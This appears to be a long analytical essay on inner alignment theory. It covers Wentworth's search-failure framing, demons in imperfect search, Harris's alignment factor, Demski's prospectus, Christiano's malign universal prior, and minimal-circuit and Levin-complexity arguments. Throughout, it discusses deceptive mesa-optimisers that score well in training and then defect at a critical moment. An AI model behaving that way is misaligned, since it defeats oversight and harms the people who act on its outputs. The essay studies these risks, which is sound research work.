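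In *Confucianism in AI Alignment*, Wentworth concludes from this that designers should repair the selection rule first. He imagines a company that chooses managers by a series of tests, which candidates soon learn to game. Even if every candidate became honest, the tests would still favour those whose habits happened to fit the loopholes. Similarly, he argues, a training process that accepts a deceptive optimiser will also accept a policy with the same behaviour and no internal search, so getting rid of the optimisers would leave the loophole open.

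This argument is good on what scores well but weaker on what training will find. Wentworth expects that a rich enough space of parameters contains a non-optimising twin for every misbehaving optimiser. But a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses, so the twin may need far more parameters and may therefore be much rarer. He accepts the general point, though only for imperfect searches. If the search does not examine every candidate, it matters how much of the space leads to each kind of misbehaviour, and he allows that misaligned optimisers may take up more of it, or be more dangerous on average, than policies that go wrong by accident.

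### Exploiting the search

An imperfect search may miss the best candidate. Worse, something the search has picked up may make it miss better candidates. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, early 2020) describes how this could begin without anyone intending it.

The post opens with a ball rolling down a hilly surface, a common picture of gradient descent. The ball responds only to the slope where it is, so a steep drop behind a small bump has no effect on it. Where two bumps push it in different directions, it ends up following one of them. Over a long descent, the ball tends to end up beside bumps that steer it strongly and keep it away from competing bumps. At first these bumps are chance features of the landscape. But if bumps that steer well tend to go on steering well, they are selected for controlling the ball's path rather than for helping it descend. Wentworth calls this selection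 process a secondary optimiser and its products demons, which can work against the original objective.

His clearest real example is a gene that biases its own inheritance. In sexual species, a parent with two variants of a gene normally passes each to half of its children, so an ordinary variant passes on five copies if the parent has ten children. A variant that reaches 90% of the children passes on 5.4 copies on average, even if it reduces the number of children to six. It therefore spreads even though its carriers have fewer offspring. Wentworth later called such genes a prototype of a true inner alignment problem, because they interfere with the random sampling that evolution uses to search.

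One of his versions is a gene that produces ever more males until the species dies out. A commenter on the demons post objected that as males become common, selection should increasingly favour daughters. The same commenter then resolved the objection by noting that the gene can be on the Y chromosome. Fathers pass that chromosome only to sons, so a variant that turns all of a father's children into sons doubles its own rate of inheritance.

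Wentworth's other examples are looser. Living things raise and lower the energy barriers between chemical states, which steers reactions that would otherwise take the easiest route to a low-energy state. Managers choose projects that make them look good, and some of these projects change how the company judges managers, which weakens the link between looking good and making money.

A gene that distorts inheritance does not search through plans, so it is not a mesa-optimiser under the 2019 definition. One commenter similarly objected that a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not yet an optimiser. Wentworth took no position on how intelligent demons would be and thought the process that produces them was the important part. His prototype therefore supports the claim that selected things can exploit a search, but gives little evidence about systems that do so by planning. Researchers have since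 found some evidence that language models can influence the effects of their own training, which is closer to the case that matters for AI.

### Tessellating Hills

Soon after the demons post, one of its readers tried to produce the effect in ordinary gradient descent. The resulting toy model, Tessellating Hills, is a search for low values of

$$L(x)=-x_0+\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j\,s_j(x).$$

The point $x$ has coordinates $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_n$. The term $-x_0$ is a steady slope that rewards movement in the $x_0$ direction. Each $s_j$ is a pattern of hills made from a few random sine waves, and it repeats every $2\pi$ in every coordinate. Because $\epsilon$ is small, the hills start out faint. But each $s_j$ is multiplied by $x_j$, so moving far along $x_7$ strengthens $s_7$. If a ridge in $s_7$ also diverts the ball along $x_7$, the ridge gets stronger as the ball moves and diverts it even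 more.

The main run used 16 patterns and $\epsilon=0.0025$, and took 5,000 steps starting from zero. Every step combined a downhill move of fixed length with random noise of roughly the same size. For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and several coordinates grew quickly. After about 4,000 steps, the ball was stuck in a valley and $x_0$ stopped rising.

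The function has no lowest point, because when $x_1$ to $x_n$ are held at zero, the hills vanish and the loss falls without limit as $x_0$ increases. The objective was well specified, and the ball started on that line, so ending up in the valley is clearly a failure of the search.

It is less clear whether this is a demon. A commenter reproduced the effect with a single pattern and suggested that the ball may just catch on the first ridge that does not run at right angles to $x_0$, with no competition between ridges. The author had found that some random seeds produced no such behaviour and took this as a sign of selection. The commenter answered that in the seed the author mentioned, the ridges were exactly at right angles to $x_0$, and that progress there also slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. The author agreed that the model was contrived, because he had built the feedback into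 the function, and that it shed little light on how common demons are. This seems fair, since the model shows that gradient descent can strengthen the obstacle that later stops it, but not that such obstacles arise in the training of real networks.

### An ordinary local optimum

A search can also fail without any of this. Suppose the maze robot has reached policy C, and the training algorithm tries only small changes to it. Skipping one coin saves no time unless the robot also changes its route, and half of a new route leads into a wall. Every small change lowers the score below 80, so the search stops at C although E and G score 100. C is a local optimum, the best policy in its neighbourhood but not the best overall. By Wentworth's proof, this is a failure of search. But C did not cause the failure, and larger changes or restarting from different parameters might well fix it.

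If the robot's own movements determine which data the algorithm sees, and a variant of C always avoids corridors where the robot would find a faster exit, the algorithm gets no samples that favour a change. Further training with the same robot only adds more one-sided data. The policy's behaviour therefore protects the policy from replacement, whether or not the robot plans this.

Readers of *Demons in Imperfect Search* asked Wentworth about this difference. He replied that a crater and a twisting valley are not inherently different, and that one has to look at how the search got there. A search with local optima may fall into the first one it meets, whereas a demon requires systematic competition between ways of steering the search. He didn't expect demons on a surface of pure noise, where a bump that steers the ball now doesn't help predict later bumps, but he could not say which quantitative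 properties of a landscape produce demons.

One reader gave the example of EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding more rules. One rule got credit by entering its own name as the creator of other successful rules. The reader suspected that the program would have stayed stuck on this trick forever, which would make the trick only a local optimum. But the rule certainly exploited the scoring, so exploitation can occur without a continuing competition among exploiters.

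A search also selects among local optima in a weaker sense. A comment under a 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter pointed out that a random start is more likely to end in a minimum with a large basin of attraction. This favours some minima over others without any feedback. A large basin may explain why C turns up in run after run, so its recurrence alone doesn't show that C manipulates the search.

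### Harris's measure of alignment for gradient descent

If inner alignment is about the search, one could try to measure it in the search itself. Edouard Harris attempted this in 2020 for a simplified language model trained by gradient descent. He treated the human designer as the base optimiser and gradient descent, not the network, as the mesa-optimiser. The designer wants a low loss $\ell$. Gradient descent, however, stops changing the parameters $\theta_j$ wherever the slopes are zero, which also happens in poor local minima. Harris therefore took its true objective to be the sum of the sizes of the slopes,

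$$g(t)=\sum_{j}\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_j}\right|,$$

evaluated at training step $t$. He defined capability on an objective as the long-run average change in it, and alignment as the ratio of two capabilities:

$$\mathrm{Cap}(\ell)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(t)-\ell(0)\big],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Cap}(\ell)}{\mathrm{Cap}(g)}.$$

In Harris's main example, two runs differ only in their starting parameters, and the first ends in the global minimum of the loss while the second ends in a local one. Suppose both start with a loss of 10 and a slope sum of 4, and their losses settle at 2 and 5. The slope sum falls to zero in both, so $\mathrm{Cap}(g)$ is $-4$ for each run. $\mathrm{Cap}(\ell)$ is $-8$ in the first run and $-5$ in the second, which gives $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=1.25$. Capabilities are negative here because lower is better. On Harris's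 account, both runs are equally capable, but the first is better aligned with the designer.

A commenter suggested looking for stable equilibria and describing them as such, without referring to a "real objective". Harris thought the objection reasonable. He conceded that his true objective was not unique, so the alignment factor isn't either. Measuring $g$ in units ten times smaller divides $\alpha$ by ten. The objection also applies to $g$ itself. Just beside the top of a hill in the loss, the slopes are close to zero, and gradient descent moves away from the top to where they are steeper. This increases $g$, which an optimiser for small slopes would not do, so the behaviour is better described as coming to rest at stable points than as pursuing flatness.

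Under these definitions, inner alignment is purely a matter of search quality and involves no learned goal. C counts as an inner failure only because the search stopped there. To cover unfamiliar data, Harris had to add a separate requirement that the alignment factor stay high when the dataset changes in expected ways. Wentworth's critics thought this requirement was the central issue.

### Ngo's objection

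In the comments on the October post, Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition would in practice make every problem an outer one. Training never reproduces deployment exactly. If a system behaves well in training and badly later, its training score was a poor proxy for its later performance, which is all that Wentworth requires for an outer failure. Even if the bad behaviour did appear in training and survived, one could say that the data contained too few examples of it. Ngo added that researchers had coined the term inner alignment for a particular kind of failure to generalise, and that classifying such failures as outer defeats the term's purpose.

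Another commenter showed how broadly the definition applies with an example in which every input is tagged 0 in training and 1 in deployment, and nothing else changes. A policy that behaves well on 0 and badly on 1 then has a perfect training score. The commenter was happy to call this an outer failure, since the tag turns "be aligned" into "be aligned during training". But then adding a harmless-looking tag can make an objective misaligned even though its reward function is unchanged.

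Wentworth replied that training and deployment need not be identical, but the method has to be robust to the differences that matter. He mentioned research on learning causal structure as a way to achieve this. Ngo contrasted Wentworth's definition with what he called the conventional view. On that view, bad behaviour is an outer problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalisation of it, would reward the behaviour highly. It is an inner problem if a mesa-optimiser chose the behaviour to further its own goals, and otherwise it is only a lack of robustness. Wentworth repeated his argument that if the reward function did not favour the behaviour, training must have failed to optimise.

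This reply does not work for G. G scores 0 when the arrow moves to a dead end, so the reward function does not favour what the robot does there. The search did not fail either, because the arrow never moved in training and nothing scored higher than G. The two cases in the proof are exhaustive only if "reward" means expected reward over the training distribution. If the reward function also applies to situations that training left out, there is a third case, in which the search finds the policy that scores highest in training but that policy scores badly in those other situations.

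Hubinger objected to Wentworth's reading of the same expectation. Wentworth had taken the formula for $\pi^{*}$ from an exchange with Hubinger and read the expectation as an average over the training distribution. Hubinger said he had meant an average over all data, including whatever the model meets in deployment, in line with his definition of outer alignment in the limit of perfect training and infinite data. On that reading, G is not optimal, and deception is always an inner alignment failure, because a deceptive model has to misbehave on some input and loses reward there.

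Wentworth pointed out that unlimited data does not determine how often each kind of case occurs. The best policy may depend on whether deployment supplies 2% of the data or 75%, because a policy can do worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones. Hubinger answered that in supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct label, a perfect model gets every input right regardless of frequency. Wentworth's counterexample was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans, which do not fully determine whether a patient has cancer. If 40% of the training patients with a certain scan have cancer, the best yes-or-no answer in training is "no", but if the figure in deployment is 60%, the best answer there is "yes". No amount of training data would reveal the change. Hubinger's definition therefore needs to specify the deployment distribution as well as unlimited data. This is roughly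 what Wentworth proposed and what Hubinger already required for reinforcement learning.

### What survives of the proof

Wentworth added an update to his post after this exchange. He accepted that the other side's definitions "cut reality at a reasonable set of joints", although he found the names misleading, and he restated his result with three conditions:

$$\text{outer alignment}+\text{no generalisation error}+\text{full optimisation}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{alignment}.$$

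Full optimisation now means the policy does as well as possible in training. No generalisation error means a policy that does well in training also does well in deployment by the same reward function. Outer alignment means that doing well by that reward function in deployment is what the designers want. In the maze, C fails to optimise fully and G has a generalisation error. A reward for touching arrows would be a failure of outer alignment, since even a policy that scored perfectly on it would walk into dead ends.

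The restated proof is valid for fixed-objective search. When the score is complete, there is no later situation to generalise to, so a bad result from a good objective can only come from a bad search. In optimisation under uncertainty, a bad result can also come from poor generalisation, and the proof gives no reason to classify that as a failure of either inner or outer alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had classified it as a failure of inner alignment, at least where a mesa-optimiser is present. Hubinger rejected the suggestion in the update that he had dropped that condition, though he thought in hindsight that "mesa-alignment" would have been a better name for the narrow concept.

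The definitions of inner and outer alignment must together cover behaviour in deployment, or some dangerous cases will count as failures of neither. One commenter gave the example of a reward function that awards 100 points for walking into lava, but is used in training where there is no lava. If outer alignment concerns only behaviour in training, and inner alignment only agreement with the reward function, then a robot that walks into lava after training counts as both inner and outer aligned. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* treats the dispute as one about how to divide responsibilities between the reward function and the training process, and recommends stating the division. This seems right for the maze cases, since both sides agree about what each policy will do.

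Wentworth also concluded that mesa-optimisers are a problem in their own right only so far as they exploit an imperfect search. He argued that generalisation errors and bad objectives occur with or without them, as the island virus shows. But mesa-optimisers may make these problems worse. A system that can work out whether it is in training may generalise much worse than a virus while still acting competently. A perfect search does not remove the concern either. If E, G and a deceptive planner all have the top training score, a perfect search still returns one of them, so it matters how many of the tied policies are planners. Wentworth's claim holds only if we assume that no such ties exist.

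He described inner alignment as conceptually easy for the same reason: one just has to optimise the objective fully. He thought it was difficult in practice because perfect optimisation is computationally intractable for many problems, and he wanted research on search algorithms that a selected system cannot exploit. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) argues that complete and precise inner alignment is unnecessary as well as very hard, because people did not get their values by fully adopting the standard of some robust grading procedure. Early stopping also suggests that complete inner alignment is unnecessary. In Wentworth's restated terms, engineers who use it accept less optimisation in exchange for less generalisation error.

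A commenter on the follow-up post gave the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator. The picture is nearly perfect, but the water drops are exact spheres and the snow falls without turbulence. Some policies drive well both in the simulator and on real roads, while others drive well only where the drops are spherical. Both kinds score perfectly in the simulator. The commenter argued that making every pixel correct would be very hard and should be unnecessary, so some part of the design has to favour some policies over others without help from the training data.

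## Inner alignment as a failure of the prior or inductive bias

Policy E, which seeks the exit, and policy G, which seeks the green arrow, tie for the best score on the training mazes, so even a perfect search cannot choose between them by score alone. Something else has to break the tie, and the choice determines what the robot does when someone moves the arrow. Demski and Hubinger locate the inner alignment problem in how a learning method fills in the information that the score leaves out.

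### Breaking a tie by description length

Suppose a learner gives each policy a prior weight of $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. E takes 12 bits and G takes 10, perhaps because "green" is easier to define from camera pixels than "exit". The learner keeps only policies that fit the training data perfectly, so policy C, which stops for coins, drops out. Bayes' rule then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one:

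$$P(G\mid\text{data})=\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-10}+2^{-12}}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8.$$

The search has made no error, because G would have four times the weight of E even if the search examined every policy and computed every score exactly. A learner that outputs the most probable policy always outputs G, and one that samples policies in proportion to their weights outputs G in four runs out of five. Ruling out G would require a maze in which the arrow has been moved.

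These weights depend on the language in which the learner describes policies, and are not estimates of how often the arrow will move. In a language with a short word for "exit" and a long one for "green", E could take 10 bits and G 12. E would then have a posterior of 0.8, even though the mazes had not changed.

Long policies can still matter if there are many of them. Suppose 64 policies behave like E in training and pursue some other goal afterwards, and each takes 15 bits. Each has 1/32 of G's weight, but together they have twice G's weight, or about 62% of the total. A learner that picks the most probable single policy would still choose G, but one that samples policies in proportion to their weight would usually choose one of the 64. Whether a preference for short descriptions protects the designers therefore depends partly on how the learner chooses a policy.

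A neural network's inductive bias is the joint effect of its architecture, random starting parameters, training step size and stopping time, which all make some solutions easier to reach than others. Nobody specifies this bias by writing down description lengths. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the view that inductive biases decide which of several behaviourally indistinguishable models training produces. It agrees with the quoted speaker that researchers don't understand these biases well.

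### Demski's core problem

In "Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus" (May 2021), Demski described the core of the problem as a missing argument. Researchers would like to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, but they know of no argument that rules out misaligned mesa-optimisers among the models that score well. His semi-formal version has four steps:

1. A rich space of models contains malign mesa-optimisers, even if they make up a small fraction of it.
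2. A powerful search restricts the output to the few models that score very well.
3. Some of the malign mesa-optimisers score very well.
4. So there is some chance that the search returns one of them.

Demski wrote the post partly because he thought some colleagues were working on the wrong problem. The 2019 paper used stories about evolution and a model's development to make mesa-optimisers plausible, and some readers took the details of these stories as conditions for the problem to arise. One person told him the problem would affect systems trained to pursue rewards but not networks that only predict text. Another hoped to shape a model's early goals coarsely, for example towards caution, before it could deceive. Demski thought that blocking one story would not affect the four steps, and that nobody knows a formal link between base objective and mesa-objective that would make even coarse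 shaping reliable.

Ngo objected in the comments that the concern also needs a plausible positive case, since otherwise "we can't yet rule it out" would justify worrying about almost anything. Demski conceded that he had overstated the importance of the missing argument. His broad positive case was that mesa-optimisers are in the search space and would score well, so it is unclear why we shouldn't expect to see them. Ngo liked this as a statement of the concern.

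The four steps establish a possibility but not its probability. The chance in step 4 could be one in two or one in $2^{1000}$, depending almost entirely on the prior or inductive bias. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher in the thread, pointed out that some good news for machine learning may be a problem here. Theorists try to prove that a network's loss has few bad local minima and many good ones. This reassures engineers who want a low loss, but more good minima also mean more places where a deceptive model could be.

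### Why low average error is not enough

A good learner makes few mistakes, which might suggest that a malign hypothesis can't do much damage. Suppose a learner predicts by weighted majority vote among hypotheses that each make definite predictions, and one hypothesis with a 12-bit description, and so a weight of $2^{-12}$, is always right. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining weight have just failed, and the learner removes them. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below $2^{-12}$, so the learner makes at most 12 mistakes, however long it runs. Over a million predictions, this is an error rate of at most 0.0012%.

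But the bound does not restrict when the mistakes happen. If exactly one of the million predictions is critical, 12 errors at random moments would include it with a probability of about one in 83,000. A hypothesis that contains a planner, however, can predict perfectly until the critical moment and err then. The learner will discard the hypothesis afterwards, which is too late if the error was catastrophic.

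Demski concludes that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions. He separates "mundane issues", such as how quickly a learner converges, from "extraordinary issues" about one-time events. Existing statistical tools are suited to the mundane issues because they deal with averages and long-run frequencies. Weighting each error by its importance would require somebody to know in advance which moments are important. A guarantee of no errors would also rule out badly timed ones, but it is hard to see how a learner with incomplete information could have such a guarantee.

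### Penalising long descriptions

Most people's first idea for a remedy is to penalise malign hypotheses by giving the learner a strong preference for short descriptions. The learner would then avoid malign hypotheses if they always had longer descriptions than benign ones. This condition has some intuitive support, since a benign hypothesis only has to predict the world, while a mesa-optimiser also has to contain a goal and a planning method. A deceptive mesa-optimiser must also reason about its training and choose when to change its behaviour.

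Demski calls the claim that we can establish such a difference "exactly wrong", since if we could, there would be no inner alignment problem. He argues partly that a model that predicts text about people already has to describe their goals, plans and lies. It may also have to describe AI training, since people write about that. A mesa-optimiser can reuse these descriptions with little overhead. Shimi asked whether keeping track of two goals, its own and the one it imitates, would still add overhead. Demski answered that systems performing complex tasks in complex environments have such overhead anyway.

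He also suggests that a short piece of added code might turn any benign hypothesis into a treacherous one. If the code took 20 bits, the treacherous version would have about a millionth of the original's weight. That weight still matters when the harm is large and many versions exist. But the modified program is longer than the original, so a learner that returns only the shortest perfect hypothesis would choose the original over it. The argument from shared information is more serious for such a learner, because it leaves open whether the shortest hypothesis is itself a planner.

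Michael Cohen, who had proposed a formal solution to inner alignment earlier in 2021, thought returning the single most probable hypothesis probably solves the problem in theory. He did not expect to settle the question, and his own proposal guards against error by acting only when all the leading hypotheses agree.

### The malign universal prior

The ideal form of a preference for short descriptions is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every program that a universal computer $U$ can run. The prior probability of a string of bits $x$ is

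$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-l(p)},$$

where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To predict the next bit, one compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. Programs that disagree with the data drop out of the sum, and the shortest of the survivors dominate it. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives an equivalent definition in terms of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. $M$ is also called the universal prior, and no computer can calculate it exactly.

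The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior may be malign. In his example, people in 2020 record a stream of bits from a camera, condition the universal prior on it and use the predictions for economically important decisions. The argument goes as follows:

1. An honest description of the camera's data is long. It has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one sensor, at one place and time, from everything in the universe.
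2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. If such a universe runs for long enough, living things with goals may evolve in it and come to control much of it. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could be enough.
3. These agents may work out that their universe has a short description, so whatever happens in it contributes to the universal prior. If other civilisations base decisions on that prior, influencing it is a way to influence those civilisations.
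4. The agents look for the simplest ways in which somebody might read bits out of their universe. In a grid world that started with one filled cell, the state of that cell over time is an obvious candidate. They arrange for the chosen places to carry their message.
5. They simulate other civilisations, identify sensors whose data feed important decisions, and output accurate predictions of those data. The program that contains them fits the evidence and keeps its weight.
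6. At a moment that matters, they output a false prediction that serves their own goals.

Only a few of the agents have to try this. If the probability that a civilisation tries is 1 in 1,000, that adds a penalty of about 10 bits to the hypothesis.

Such a roundabout program could have more weight than an honest one because the agents need fewer bits to pick out the camera. They ignore almost all of the universe and concentrate on sensors that matter for decisions. Suppose it takes 100 bits to pick out this camera from everything in our universe, but only 40 to pick it out from the sensors worth manipulating. Christiano thought the agents' share of the prior might exceed one in a billion, which corresponds to 30 bits. Their hypothesis then takes 70 bits and the honest one at least 100, so theirs has about a billion times more weight. The figures of 100 and 40 are invented, and the conclusion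 depends on them. If the agents needed 80 bits to pick out the right sensor, their hypothesis would take 110 bits, and the honest one could have more weight.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which a single error would be enough to cause harm. People ask an inductor to predict what somebody will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and they act on the prediction before the year is over. If the prediction is false, they find out only when the true answer arrives.

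### Objections to the argument

In the usual formal set-up, a program writes its output to a tape that it never reads, so the agents in a simulated universe cannot see which events end up on the tape. For every program that writes a 1 for some event, there is an equally short one that writes a 0. The agents therefore have to guess both the channel and the code. Christiano answered that they can use many channels at once and choose messages in proportion to how probable each channel is. They would then lose only about one bit to a simple reversal of 0 and 1, but much more to a more complicated code.

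Critics also doubt that simple places make likely channels. If a simple place produced the right data, a much shorter program could produce the same data without the rest of the universe. This seems right for a place that the agents leave alone. But once they take it over, its data depend on their work, and a shorter program would have to reproduce that work.

Another objection is that inhabitants who believe their existence depends on staying useful would presumably try to stop anyone from sending a false prediction, since it would remove the agents' program from the predictor's hypotheses. Christiano's argument tolerates considerable resistance, because a low probability of success is equivalent to only a few bits of added complexity, but it requires that the agents trying to send false predictions can control the output at all.

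In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist raised a doubt about computing power. The agents have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, yet they live inside one of the programs it runs. The argument therefore works only if controlling the prior takes much less computation than using it. A reply under the post accepted that a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but pointed out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Such a gap is easy to imagine with the exact universal prior, which takes unlimited computation, but much less clear with a realistic approximation.

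In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a more basic objection, which he used to hold. If the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should believe that too, and the prediction is not an attack. He has since partly changed his mind, because even if the belief is reasonable, people who act on the prediction may still do what the simulators want. A comment on his post suggests that malign priors are therefore more a problem of decision theory than of belief. If the simulators interfere only because it works, an agent that refuses to respond gives them no reason to try.

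The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal computer, just as the lengths of E and G depended on the language. Changing the computer changes description lengths by at most a constant, but a constant of 30 bits would be enough to reverse the result of the example above. One could try leaving the doubtful parts of the prior unspecified and planning for the worst case. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* warns that an AI built this way might never do anything (the maze robot, for example, would stay at the entrance), because some remaining hypothesis always implies that acting is worse.

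### Penalising computation

Simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so one might penalise computation instead of length. Most simply, the learner could pick the circuit with the fewest logic gates that fits the data. A small circuit has too few gates to simulate a civilisation, and any calculation that does not improve the answer adds gates, so minimising size should remove scheming. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether minimal circuits are free of "daemons", by which he meant agents that predict well only as long as it suits them. A natural way to prove that they are would be to show how to remove the scheming from any circuit that contains a daemon and get a smaller circuit. But the scheming may be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure can separate them.

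We should expect a minimal circuit to use clever methods that replace exponential calculations with shorter ones, wherever such methods exist. Much of classical AI consists of these methods. Some people instead expect the smallest circuit to be a table of answers, which would be harmless, but Demski points out that tables grow exponentially. With 30 binary inputs, a complete table has about a billion entries, whereas a search method that needs $30^3$ steps takes 27,000.

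There are also counterexamples. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person would say after thinking for $n$ steps, where $n$ can be anything up to $k$. An honest circuit needs $k$ simulated steps plus a switch that picks out step $n$. A smaller circuit leaves out the switch and always reports the final step. If the person resolves never to use the extra time to change their answer on inputs that could appear in training, the smaller circuit fits the training data perfectly, so the search for a small circuit removes the switch that kept the prediction honest. On later inputs, the person can use the extra time for something else.

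Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives a more general argument. Suppose that for some range of tasks, the fastest method of searching for a good model finds a deceptive model on at least one task. If all the tasks are combined into a single, very varied one, the smallest circuit for the combined task has to do the searching itself, and it uses the fastest method. It will therefore find the deceptive model on that one task and act on it. The argument depends on the fact that the fastest search method does not necessarily find the fastest model, so the safety of small models doesn't guarantee the safety of models that small search methods produce.

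The proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. It shows that if fast searches sometimes find models with a given property, then some minimal circuits have it too, but it assumes that such searches sometimes find deceptive models. Critics have also questioned whether searching at run time is the most efficient solution on current tasks and architectures. Gradient descent doesn't look for minimal circuits in any case, since designers fix the size of the network beforehand.

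### Levin complexity

A learner can also penalise both length and running time. For a program of $l$ bits that takes $t$ steps, Levin complexity is

$$\mathrm{Kt}=l+\log_2 t.$$

A program with description length $l$ and running time $t$ has prior weight $2^{-l}/t = 2^{-(l+\log_2 t)}$, so doubling the running time lowers this weight as much as adding one bit to the description. Demski generalises this by replacing the logarithm with any increasing function $f$. The cost is then $2^{l+f(t)}$, which ranks programs in the same order as $l+f(t)$.

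The choice of $f$ limits how much computation is worthwhile. A program that needs $n$ bits of information can store them, for a penalty of $n$, or compute them in $t$ steps, for a penalty of $f(t)$ plus the length of the short code for the calculation. Ignoring that code, computing has the smaller penalty as long as $f(t)<n$. For 20 bits, $f(t)=\log_2 t$ allows about a million steps, while $f(t)=\sqrt{t}$ allows only 400. If dangerous planning needed cubic time, for example, one could rule it out by choosing an $f$ that limits computation to quadratic time.

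Demski gives two reasons why this may not work. First, people do roughly the same amount of thinking for each thing they say or do, so their total computation grows only in proportion to their output. Any system that runs for a long time must be allowed at least that much computation, so no such ceiling excludes human-like intelligence. Second, a system can spread a dangerous calculation across many outputs. If it has to crack a password before it can cause harm, and this takes a million steps, it can do one step with each of its first million outputs. An AI that controls air traffic for years would have enough time to do this. Shimi added in the thread that even if some ceiling did exclude mesa-optimisers, it might be too low for the resulting systems to be useful.

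Penalising time can even make matters worse. Hubinger and colleagues called it a "double-edged sword", because a mesa-optimiser that fully models the base objective may need more time than one that pursues a simple proxy. Suppose E has to map the maze, which takes 64 steps, while G looks for something green in 4. Their Levin complexities are $12+6=18$ and $10+2=12$. G's complexity is now lower by 6 bits instead of 2, so its posterior rises from 0.8 to about 0.98. Demski reports a similar argument that time pressure favours systems with explicit values, since they can decide which calculations are worth the time. He thought there was too little evidence to judge whether penalising time helps or hurts, which still seems right.

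### The bias of neural networks

Engineers don't use any of these priors. In the discussion of Demski's post, Hubinger argued that even if deceptive models were always more complicated than honest ones, an inner alignment problem would remain, because the inductive bias of neural networks could be malign while the universal prior was benign. He wasn't sure the two were closely connected. Cohen agreed. Demski replied that in such a case he would argue strongly for abandoning neural networks and approximating the universal prior more directly, though he admitted this would mean giving up a lot.

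Hubinger also drew a different practical lesson. He mainly stressed that whatever prior people use in practice will probably be malign, so a training method that defeats the known arguments for malignity is significant progress. Demski had criticised such work for attacking illustrations. The two differ mainly over standards of proof. Removing every known reason to expect G does not prove that training will find E, but it should make G less likely if those reasons were good.

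The universal prior may still be informative about networks. In 2024 and 2025, theorists returned to Solomonoff induction as a possible part of the explanation for why large deep learning networks generalise so well. Networks tend to learn simple functions, meaning functions whose outputs vary smoothly with their inputs. Gradient descent also often finds a solution that works on new data, even when many other parameter settings fit the training set perfectly and fail elsewhere. This is evidence that training does not pick at random among all the solutions that fit.

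However, it doesn't transfer directly to goals. Christiano's simulated civilisations are an unlikely danger for a network with a fixed and fairly small amount of computation per output. A bias towards smooth functions should also disfavour a model that behaves well except on one rare trigger, since that requires a sharp change in behaviour. This bias offers less protection where deployment differs from training throughout, because a smooth function can change a great deal over a large distance. In the maze, both E and G may be simple. If a network's first layers detect colour easily but the layout of corridors only with difficulty, its bias towards simple functions will favour G.

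## Whether the prior is part of the objective

Demski and Hubinger would call a network's bias towards policy G, which seeks the green arrow, an inner alignment problem. Wentworth would call it an outer alignment problem, because he thinks an objective includes the data and the prior that go with it. In his view, designers who leave a bad prior in place have not finished specifying what they want. He argued this in 2021 in the comments on Demski's prospectus, and Demski disputed it in several replies.

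### What an objective needs

Wentworth's simplest example is an image classifier. Suppose engineers train a classifier $h$ on pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ measures how wrong each answer is. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that swaps "true" and "false". Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),\sigma(y_i)\big).$$

Swapping the labels in the dataset produces the same sum as writing the swap into the loss function, and the same classifier, which gets every answer backwards. A loss function with a built-in swap is obviously a bad objective, so Wentworth concludes that a dataset with swapped labels should count as one too. He adds that engineers often use the same loss function on different datasets and get systems that do completely different things.

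He extends the point to the prior of an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $u$ is its utility function and $X$ is a variable in its model of the world. The expectation is undefined without probabilities for $X$. Since $X$ belongs to the model, it may not correspond to anything in the world.

The maze robot illustrates how closely scores and probabilities depend on each other. If the arrow has a 10% chance of moving, policies E, G and C have expected scores of 100, 90 and 80. A designer could instead assume a 50% chance and rescale the scores to compensate.

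| Policy | Scores used with a 10% chance (arrow stays / moves) | Scores used with a 50% chance (arrow stays / moves) | Expected score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: seeks the exit | 100 / 100 | 180 / 20 | 100 |
| G: seeks the arrow | 100 / 0 | 180 / 0 | 90 |
| C: collects coins first | 80 / 80 | 144 / 16 | 80 |

The rescaling multiplies the scores for an unmoved arrow by 1.8, which is 0.9 divided by 0.5, and the scores for a moved arrow by 0.2. An optimiser would choose the same policy either way, so nobody could tell from its choice which prior it had used.

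Wentworth's argument, in steps, is roughly this:

1. An objective ranks candidates only in combination with data and, for a Bayesian agent, a prior.
2. A change to one of these can have the same effect as a change to another.
3. Designers who ask what they want therefore have to answer with all of them at once.
4. If their answer is right, the candidate with the best score is aligned.
5. The only inner alignment problem left is a subagent that exploits an imperfect search to keep it from finding that candidate.

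Steps 4 and 5 repeat his earlier proof about imperfect search, but the data and prior now belong to the objective.

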